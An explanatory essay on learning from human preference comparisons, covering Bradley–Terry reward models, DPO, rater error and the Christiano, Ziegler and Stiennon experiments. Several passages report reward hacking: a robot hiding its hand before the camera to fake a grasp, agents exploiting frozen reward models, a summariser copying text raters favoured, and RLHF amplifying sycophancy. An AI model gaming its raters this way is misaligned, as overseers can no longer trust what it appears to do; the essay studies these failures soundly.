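# Learning from human rankings of model outputs, and what the raters must already know

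## What a ranking of outputs tells a model, and what the rater must know

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of which of its outputs are better. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and developers then train the system towards outputs that people are predicted to prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to modern neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. By 2023 it was the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models (Casper, Davies and colleagues, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). Developers now also train language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes preference judgements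 as still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

With human rankings, developers don't have to write a formula for good behaviour, which nobody knows how to do for most useful tasks. But the result depends on the raters, who must know what the model should have done and be able to tell which output does it.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips because tomorrow he has his first ever date, with a girl he met at a festival a few days ago. They will cycle to the beach, and he doesn't know what to bring or do there. One model's summary mentions the girl, the beach and the request for advice. Another model's summary adds that this is his first date ever, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous and excited. A rater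 (a person who compares or scores outputs) reads the post and both summaries and picks the better one.

That pick is a comparison, and training uses almost nothing else from the rater. Some interfaces let people grade how much better one answer is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce the grade to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, according to Lambert in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. If the rater ranks several outputs, the ranking breaks down into pairs. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

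### From comparisons to scores

The standard way of turning comparisons into scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater picking one output over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

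The log odds of preferring $y_1$ equal the score gap. Equal scores mean an even split between raters, a gap of 1 means that about 73% choose the higher-scoring output, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players is used to estimate who will win. Since only differences matter, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change any prediction. Scores therefore have no fixed zero point, and a high score doesn't prove that a summary is good enough to use.

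Nobody can collect comparisons on every possible summary, so developers train a reward model, a neural network that takes in the post and a summary and puts out one number. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a language model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training to imitate demonstrations (examples of the wanted output that people wrote or performed). They replaced nothing in it and added a final layer that outputs the score. Writing $y_w$ for the summary that the rater picked and $y_l$ for the one that lost, the training loss is

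$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons. The loss is small when the winner's score is well above the loser's and large when the order is reversed. For one pair that many raters have compared, it is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of raters who picked each summary.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves the general version. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model brings its predictions as close as the model allows to the preference frequencies in the data, whatever process produced those frequencies and whether or not the raters were right. If some set of scores reproduces all the frequencies, fitting finds it.

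Sometimes no set of scores can match people's preferences exactly. Majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no three numbers can be ordered that way. Scores can also fail when the majorities agree on one ranking, because the log odds for A over C must equal those for A over B plus those for B over C. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found that votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two language models, violate this requirement by more than sampling noise would explain. In either case, the fitted scores are a compromise that only approximates the preferences.

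### From scores to a trained model

The model in training is the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. In reinforcement learning the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Developers do not let it chase the score without limit. They subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of the model it started from:

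$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The second matters because, with too much optimisation, the score can keep rising while the quality that raters see falls (overoptimisation).

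This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$. For any two outputs, the final odds are the starting odds times $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$, where the gap is the difference between their scores, so halving $\beta$ squares that factor. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows which outputs training favors and how strongly.

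Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran the formula backwards. If each score determines a best policy, then each policy is the best one for some score, and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible outputs that no one can compute in practice. It depends on the prompt alone, though, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains can go straight into the loss:

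$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on this loss in a single stage, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as effective as the longer procedure on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO simplifies the engineering but makes the same assumption about the labels, as Rafailov and colleagues say and as *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) notes of direct methods generally. Mistakes in the comparisons damage a DPO policy in the same way as a policy trained with a reward model.

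### What the rater must know

People easily confuse three quantities when they say that a model "learned what humans prefer". *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives each its own symbol, but this section uses plain names.

- *Quality* is how well an output serves the intended behaviour, meaning what the person whom the system serves, or its designer, wants it to do, whether or not anyone has written that down.
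- The *verdict* is what a rater says of the output, usually after a limited time.
- The *predicted verdict* is the score that the reward model gives as its estimate of what raters would say.

Training raises the reward model's prediction of how raters would judge an answer. Whether raters' actual judgments improve too depends on how well the reward model imitates them, and it can do so poorly. In experiments that isolated superficial features of answers, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that the model's preference went against the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The features correlated positively with the preferences of the reward models (+0.36) and slightly negatively with those of people (−0.12). These tests targeted known weaknesses, so the 39.4% figure doesn't estimate how often reward models err in ordinary use. But it weakens the case for treating a reward model's score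 as what people think. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls the accuracy of a reward model a proxy for a proxy, because developers ultimately care about the policy that training produces.

A better reward model can predict raters' verdicts more accurately, but it can't correct verdicts that misjudge the quality of an output, so even a perfect reward model would reproduce the raters' mistakes.

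A rater's verdict follows quality only if the rater knows what was wanted and can tell which output delivers it. Casper and colleagues divide the problems with human feedback in a similar way, separating evaluators who pursue the wrong goals from evaluators who cannot judge the output well. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that faithfully convey a post to someone who cannot read it. A rater who believes that a summary should be catchy may study the beach post carefully and still pick the wrong summary. A rater who understands the criterion but skims the post may miss a detail and pick the same one. Better instructions would help only the first rater and more time only the second, but their labels are identical in the data.

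What was wanted can be more or less clear. Stiennon and colleagues defined the task by their own judgement and coached the raters towards it. On a sample of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement is surely carelessness, but people who set a task can also differ over what a good result looks like.

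A rater must know what was wanted, but she does not have to state it as a rule or be able to do the task herself. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that users often understand their objective only implicitly, which is one reason reward functions are hard to design by hand. A rater of the beach summaries may not know how many extra words a detail is worth, yet still choose well when she sees both texts. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for behaviour that people can "recognize" without being able to demonstrate it, and a rater who writes clumsily can still judge summaries well.

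The only ability the method requires of raters is recognizing a good output, and for some tasks this is no easier than doing the work. Leike and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no question, where the rater has to find out the answer to know whether "yes" is correct. They propose asking for an explanation too, since checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one.

### Random errors and shared errors

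Suppose many raters compare two summaries of the beach post. One is accurate. The other reads well but falsely says that the man and the girl have been together for three years. A hurried rater could miss the error, because the post does mention three years with a girlfriend.

Suppose first that 70% of raters pick the sound summary. The fitted score gap is then $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, in its favour. The other 30% made mistakes for unrelated reasons, and in a small sample those mistakes could by chance be overrepresented. The standard error of the gap is $1/\sqrt{n \times 0.7 \times 0.3}$ for $n$ independent labels, or 0.22 for 100 labels and 0.02 for 10,000. As labels accumulate, the estimate settles near 0.85, correctly favouring the sound summary.

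Collecting more labels averages out chance variation, but it doesn't correct for raters who answer at random. If a quarter of these raters had tossed a coin instead of reading, the share for the sound summary would fall from 70% to 65% and the gap from 0.85 to 0.62, however many labels were collected. The sound summary would still rank first, and for many purposes the order is what matters. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such lapses in their model by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. The experiments in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) suggest that reward models can tolerate much more noise than that. With a quarter of the training labels randomly corrupted, accuracy on RewardBench, a test in which guessing scores 50%, was 80.4%, close to the result with clean labels. With three quarters corrupted, it was 72.2%. It fell to about chance, at 53.2%, only when all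 the labels were random.

Suppose now that the false summary wins 70% of the comparisons. The gap is again 0.85, but with the wrong sign. Going from 100 labels to 10,000 again cuts the standard error from about 0.22 to 0.02, but the estimate now converges on the wrong value. A developer who watches only the statistics will see the estimate get more precise and will have no reason to worry.

Suppose the two summaries start out equally likely. The best policy's odds of producing the false one then depend on the gap and on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as the split among the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, they are about 4,800 to 1, so the careful 30% have almost no influence on the model's behaviour, although no rater has changed their opinion. DPO with an ideal fit gives the same odds because it solves the same problem.

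The starting model offers only limited protection. If it were 100 times as likely to produce the sound summary as the false one, the policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would still be about 48 times as likely to produce the false one. The starting odds would have to be closer to a million to one for the sound summary to stay well ahead. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the general result behind this arithmetic for sycophancy, the habit of pleasing or agreeing with people at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Optimisation makes an unwanted behaviour more common when outputs that show it have a higher average exponential weight than outputs that don't, and the effect fades when the starting model almost never, or almost always, behaves that way. Drawing several answers and keeping the one with the highest score has a similar effect, even without further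 training.

Errors can matter even when they are much smaller than one shared by 70% of raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters whose judgement shifts under strain. In one illustration, a fifth of the labels are made under strain, and each of those is 15 percentage points more likely to favour a certain style. That moves an even split to 53 against 47, a reward gap of only 0.12. At $\beta = 0.1$, this gap still multiplies the odds of the favoured style by more than three. The numbers are invented and the paper tests no raters, so it is an argument about what such a bias would do if it existed.

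The same paper distinguishes two things that are both called correlated error. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 who share conditions, and the correlation within a group is 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. This makes the estimate less certain but does not bias it. Bias arises when something pushes the raters' errors in one direction, which can happen even if every rater works alone.

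### Why the labels cannot reveal the error

In Xing's account, a shared push could come from whatever sways raters before they have looked closely, such as a familiar format or a concise answer. A comparison can be hard because the two outputs are about equally good, or because one is much better and the difference is hidden. Both cases tend to produce a split near fifty-fifty, so a Bradley–Terry fit assigns both a small gap in quality. Xing writes the log odds of a label as a default, which captures these early influences, plus the true difference multiplied by the rater's attention.

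Collecting more labels can make up for low attention on its own. The number needed to tell which output is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so raters who attend half as closely have to supply about four times as many. More labels don't correct a default, such as a preference for smooth prose. Suppose a fully attentive reader would favour the sound beach summary by 2 on the log-odds scale, hurried raters give a fifth of full attention, and smooth prose is worth 1.25 to the false summary. The sound summary's net advantage is then 0.4 minus 1.25, or −0.85, so the false summary wins 70% of the time. If attention is the same for every pair and each output has its own fixed default, Bradley–Terry scores fit such data perfectly, so a good fit is little evidence that the ranking is right.

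Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even without a default. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B, both are better than C, and the majority gets every pair right. But raters attend ten times as closely to B against C as to A against C. B therefore beats C by a much wider margin than A does, and the fitted scores put B above A.

One reply is that statisticians know how to model bad raters. The reward model could include parameters for each rater, or effects for each kind of item, and subtract the bias. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* treats this as the strongest version of the standard view and grants that the tools exist, but argues that we still need to distinguish kinds of inconsistency. I think Xing's objection is more fundamental because it applies to any estimator. Without further assumptions, many different combinations of quality, attention and default produce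 the same comparison probabilities. In the beach example, the 70% could arise because the false summary really is better or because raters missed the error.

To tell those worlds apart, developers need evidence besides the picks. Response times may help. Xing found that in a perceptual comparison task they carried information that single labels did not about how far apart the options were. For the beach post, a more direct method is to have someone with enough time check both summaries against what the man wrote.

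## Robots and Atari games trained from comparisons

Unlike summaries of the beach post, Atari games come with a score, and so do simulated robot tasks that someone has already written as a formula. Researchers can hide the score from an agent (a program that acts step by step in an environment), train it on human comparisons alone, and then use the score to measure how much it learned. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind did this with far more complex tasks than earlier work had managed.

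The idea was older. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) had already asked which of two short stretches of behaviour was better. But they assumed that preferences measure closeness to an unknown target policy built from hand-coded features. A program following the same assumptions gave the answers in place of people. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) inferred a reward from preferences and then optimised it, which is the basic approach of the 2017 study. But they asked about whole runs and kept to small problems where hand-coded features were enough. Christiano and colleagues replaced the features with neural networks and the whole runs with short clips. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, in less than ten times the human time.

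### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment and trains by reinforcement learning on the reward model's predictions.
2. The software takes pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a rater, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software throws away every "can't tell".

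The reward model assigns a reward to each moment of play, and a clip's score is the sum of those rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two clips' scores into a probability $P$ that a rater prefers the first clip. Because 10% of answers are assumed to be random, the model changes $P$ to $0.9P + 0.05$. The prediction therefore never drops below 5%, which limits how much a rater who hits the wrong key on an obvious pair can change the scores.

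The agent's reward is the average of three reward models, each trained on a different random resample of the answers. To choose which pairs to show the rater, the software drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and kept those on which the three models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) also found no gain from this method in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up from the same two organisations, and went back to random pairs.

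Christiano and colleagues tried to ensure that the agent learned only from the comparisons. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and stopped the simulator from ending an episode when a robot fell over, since the agent could have learned from the ending that falling is bad.

Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, and a short guide told them what counted as good in each task. They were to judge Hopper, a one-legged robot, by how well its body moved to the right, and to use height only to break ties. Before rating an Atari game, they had to play it themselves for five minutes. Because the guide largely defined the goal, the raters only had to see which clip came closer to it.

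### What a few hours of rating achieved

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Raters took 3 to 5 seconds per pair on average, and no experiment required more than about five hours of their time. But training on the learned reward was less stable, and each result with human labels comes from a single run.

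The Atari games were harder than the robot tasks. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents learned a good deal on most of the seven games but often fell short of agents trained on the game's score. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

Raters saw very little of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues put the share at about 0.1% in the abstract published in 2017, and at "less than 1%" in a later version. The later wording fits the Atari runs better, because 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million total.

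Matching a known score doesn't show that the method works for tasks without one, which are the tasks that need it. For one such task, the team taught the Hopper robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, with 900 comparisons made in under an hour. In that time the agent gained about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Team members also spent two hours writing a reward formula for backflips, and by their own account the resulting backflip was much less elegant. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught an agent to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it.

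For these new behaviours, the researchers did the rating themselves and also judged the outcome. The backflip is good evidence that an hour of comparisons can convey a goal that is awkward to write down, but it doesn't show whether contractors could have conveyed it.

### Why comparisons

Someone who can't write a reward formula could instead record a person doing the task and have the agent copy the recording or infer a reward from it. This doesn't work well for a backflip, because few people could steer Hopper's joints through one, though almost anyone can recognise it. Demonstrating a task gets harder with robots that have many joints and bodies unlike ours. Copying also makes the agent's performance depend on the demonstrator's skill. Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons on nine Atari games, and their human expert played one of them, Enduro, rather poorly. On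 that game, agents beat the expert in every condition but did worse when demonstrations were added.

The same experiments show a limit to the argument, because a rater can only choose between things the policy already does. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require long exploration before any reward, agents trained from comparisons alone made no progress, even though the rater was a program that knew the score. They needed demonstrations to reach situations where comparisons could help them learn.

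Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks and the new behaviours, though they report no figures for this. They also tested which format trains better when the rater is perfect, by having a program supply either comparisons or the exact reward total of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari, where the team reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better.

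A comparison records which of two results is better, but not by how much. Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing 10 points with 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100. They say this is part of the reason their agents did badly at Seaquest, a submarine game. The comparisons didn't show how much more bringing rescued divers to the surface is worth than continuing to shoot enemies.

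Later evidence from language models makes the choice between marks and comparisons look less important. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had raters mark both answers in a pair on a five-point scale, then choose the better one and say how much better it was. On RewardBench, the best reward model trained on helpfulness marks scored 93.0, and the best trained from scratch on comparisons scored 92.7. Training on comparisons did this well only when strong preferences were given more weight; using only which answer was better, the score was 91.5. A model trained first on marks and then on weighted comparisons reached 93.7.

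The gain from combining the two formats suggests that each contains information the other lacks. When raters gave two answers the same mark for helpfulness, they still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. The data are less clear on whether people compare answers more consistently than they score them. Agreement on the raw comparisons was moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878, above the 0.791 for helpfulness marks, but only after Wang and colleagues removed outlying labels and the pairs on which raters disagreed.

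### What human error cost

To measure the effect of human mistakes, Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a synthetic rater, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. To match the program on the robot tasks, people had to supply between one and about two labels for each synthetic one. On Atari, human labels usually did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often matched the results of 40% fewer synthetic labels. The team suspected that the gap came from labeling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors on the same run, and irregular working hours, which bunched the labels on narrow stretches of play.

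Qbert was the clearest failure. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour, and an agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. With synthetic labels, agents eventually did nearly as well as with ordinary reinforcement learning. The raters' guide stated the goal plainly, but a second or two of hopping can be confusing to watch. Longer clips give more context but take longer to judge. Christiano and colleagues had picked the shortest length at which raters didn't spend most of their time working out what was happening, which may have been too short for Qbert.

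On two tasks, people did better than the program. For Ant, a walking robot, raters had instructions to put standing upright before speed. The official reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the raters' version was more useful. In Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it has little chance to learn from the score. Raters rewarded any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their comparisons outperformed one trained on the real score with the same kind of algorithm.

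Researchers call giving credit for intermediate steps like this reward shaping, and it can go wrong. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, human labels did clearly worse than synthetic ones in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. Raters of Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and collecting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, raters punished dying, which doesn't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. The raters could see what happened in the clips, but they were teaching a different goal from the one the researchers measured.

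The synthetic rater also has a weakness as a benchmark. It measures how far a person's choices depart from the score, so choices made for any other goal count as errors. Someone who prefers to keep the explorer in Montezuma's Revenge alive has not made an error in any ordinary sense.

Ordinary mistakes by raters were a smaller problem, at least in these games. Ibarz and colleagues found that their raters mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. Adding mistakes at those rates to synthetic labels did little harm in most games, with Montezuma's Revenge the exception. Wrong labels can do more harm in robot tasks. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) used a standard preference method to train a simulated arm to press a button. The arm succeeded 16% of the time when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 2.3% of the time when 15% were wrong. Adding a rough hand-written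 reward, based on distances between the arm, the object and the goal, to the learned one raised those success rates to 98.8% and 46%. The reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* tolerated far more noise, but they were tested on ranking finished answers, which is easier than guiding a policy through thousands of small steps.

### What raters never saw, and what they couldn't see

An agent can also go wrong when every label is correct. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons from the synthetic rater at the start of training. Some of the Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. They kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

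*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's post on the work, explains how an agent can learn strange behaviour after the feedback stops. The agent keeps reaching situations that no rater has judged, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Where it overestimates the reward, the agent learns whatever behaviour leads there, however strange.

A better reward model doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed, a clear case of overoptimisation. When raters keep labelling during training, they can mark a loophole down once the agent starts to use it often. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only with frozen models.

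That remedy depends on the rater noticing the problem. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters presumably knew what a grasp was, but they couldn't judge depth from that angle, so more comparisons just gave them more chances to mistake a false grasp for a real one. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could estimate depth.

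The post describes the incident in a few sentences and doesn't report how many raters the robot fooled or how well it grasped afterwards. The incident does show that training a system on raters' approval can lead it to exploit what they can't see. Theorists have since formally studied this problem of raters who see only part of what happens. The fix was specific to this case, because the team had to know that depth was the problem before they could draw the lines.

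### Whether people judge clips by summed reward

All of these experiments assume that a rater tends to prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Researchers call this the partial return model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, set it against the regret model, in which people judge how well the agent decided. The regret of a clip $\sigma$ is what the agent gave up by not acting optimally:

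$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big( V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \big)$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the total reward from playing optimally from situation $s_t$ onward, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the total reward from taking action $a_t$ there and playing optimally afterward. The two are equal when $a_t$ is a best action, so such an action adds nothing to the regret.

In one of their examples, a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose it starts 10 moves from the goal and can score at most 40. In clip A it drives three moves the wrong way and picks up two coins, for a total of −1. In clip B it drives three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. The partial return model puts these totals into the Bradley–Terry formula and predicts that about 88% of raters choose A. But after A the vehicle is 13 moves from the goal and can finish with at most 36, which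 is 4 short of the original maximum, so A has a regret of 4. B has no regret, and the regret model predicts that 98% choose B. If people do choose B, an algorithm that assumes summed reward will assign something in B's three moves a value greater than two coins.

People's preferences seem closer to the regret model. Knox and colleagues reported in 2022 that it fitted a set of human preferences better than summed reward did, and that the rewards learned with it were closer to the true reward. The Enduro raters' judgments are also consistent with the regret model. They gave credit for gaining on a car before the agent scored any points, although their guide told them to judge only what happened in the clip.

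Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether raters could learn to judge the way the algorithm assumes. They taught people the rules and exact rewards of a small delivery game, so everyone knew the goal. Showing each clip's total reward, or its regret, shifted choices towards that measure, in groups of about 40 people. Training people to calculate one of the two measures also shifted their choices towards it, in groups of 10. Rewording the question had less effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards total reward, and asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

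Training in summed reward carried over to a different game, but training in regret did not, perhaps because working out regret tired people. Even so, the untrained raters' choices fitted regret better than the trained raters' choices fitted summed reward. In the original game, training people in summed reward made their choices fit it more closely, but the reward functions learned from their labels led to worse behaviour. The team attributes this to the difficulty of recovering the reward from such labels.

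These are small groups playing a simple game, but they show that even when raters know the goal and see everything, the developer still has to know how raters turn that knowledge into a choice. Cao and colleagues had five volunteers make 400 comparisons for their robot arm. They displayed each clip's total reward, but only as a soft reference, because people don't judge by the total alone. The issue has mattered less for language models so far, since raters usually compare single complete answers, where the two models of how raters choose largely coincide. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect it to matter more when language models are trained on longer sequences of decisions.

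## Summaries trained from comparisons

Two years after the Atari experiments, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues moved from clips to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They started from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters that could already write fluent English. They also built the reward model from GPT-2, so neither network had to learn English from raters.

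Reading takes longer than watching a two-second clip, so to get more information from each reading, the team showed raters four outputs for one prompt and asked them to pick the best. The loss extends the Bradley–Terry loss to four options. The predicted probability that a rater picks an output is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores.

Two of the four tasks were about style. GPT-2 continued a passage from a book for about a sentence, and raters picked the happiest continuation or the most vividly descriptive one, depending on the task. Raters preferred the model trained on 5,000 labels to the original GPT-2 for 88% of passages in the happiness task and 86% in the description task. Training on 20,000 labels improved these results almost no further. Raters needed little prior knowledge for these tasks, since most people can tell whether a sentence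 is cheerful.

Raters judged only the style, and the team relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The team also trained a policy without the penalty, rewarding it based on a program's estimate of how positive its text was. That policy wrote cheerful but incoherent text, with phrases like "instantly easily easily easily!"

### A summariser that copied

The other two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The team used 60,000 labels per task and collected most of them during training, when raters judged the current policy's outputs. The team also retrained the reward model 19 times during this process.

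The team evaluated the trained summariser on 1,024 texts from each source. Three raters chose between two summaries of each text. The table shows the share of texts on which the majority preferred the trained summariser.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Reference summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
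| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

It seems unlikely that a 2019 model really wrote better summaries than people 96% of the time, and Ziegler and colleagues called this result worrisome. The last row helps explain the result. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. It chose what to copy, and almost never began with the post's opening words when those were a greeting. But GPT-2 already skipped greetings before any training on comparisons, so the model may not have learned this from the raters.

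One advantage of copying is that a sentence lifted from a post usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each source, and 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries made only claims that the text supported. For the model fine-tuned on human summaries, the numbers were 8 and 19. To that extent the raters did what the researchers asked, since they had been told to mark down information that didn't appear in the text but hadn't been told to mark down copying.

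Ziegler and colleagues did not think this fully explained why raters liked copied sentences so much more than human summaries. They suspected that raters were saving time by mainly looking for copying, since checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is right.

The agreement figures fit that suspicion, although the paper reports them inconsistently. With four options, random picks would agree 25% of the time, and two researchers agreed on about 61% of the Reddit comparisons. In the appendix, a researcher and a rater agreed on 38% and two raters agreed on 46%, but the main text gives 46% as the researcher–rater figure. If the appendix is right, the raters agreed with each other more than with the researchers who set the task, which is what we'd expect if the raters shared a rule of their own. The margins of error are wide enough that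 the gap could be chance.

We can't answer this question from the wins in the table, because they were judged by the same pool of raters whose labels trained the model. The wins show that training produced summaries those raters prefer.

The problem was hard to catch because raters labelled outputs while the model was training. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, mixed in test questions with known answers, but it had written them from the original model's outputs. As training changed the model's outputs, raters could have told the test questions from the real ones. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels.

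Raters also had no way to raise an alarm. A bug in the code once reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty while the team slept. Because raters had been instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the policy learned to write only that, in fluent English. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like the cord on Toyota's assembly lines, which would have let any rater stop the run.

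### Training raters to match the researchers

Stiennon and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, designed their study around these failures. They replaced live labelling with batches, sending raters a large set of comparisons, retraining the models on everything collected so far, and then sending the next set. This gave them time to check the labels before training on them.

The researchers defined the task as writing summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". Their own judgment was the standard, and they hired raters only because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. This meant they could measure rater error by comparing any rater's pick with their own.

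Before hiring most of the raters, the researchers did many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few early recruits. New raters then went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. On some comparisons, they were immediately told which summary the researchers had picked and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They paid raters by the hour, so raters earned nothing extra by rushing. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, at office hours or in video calls, and the researchers dismissed the weakest performers as the project went on.

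The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. They gave no formula for weighing one against another; raters were expected to learn this through practice and feedback. Raters also had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post. This step exposed gaps in muddled summaries that someone who had just read the post could easily fill in without noticing.

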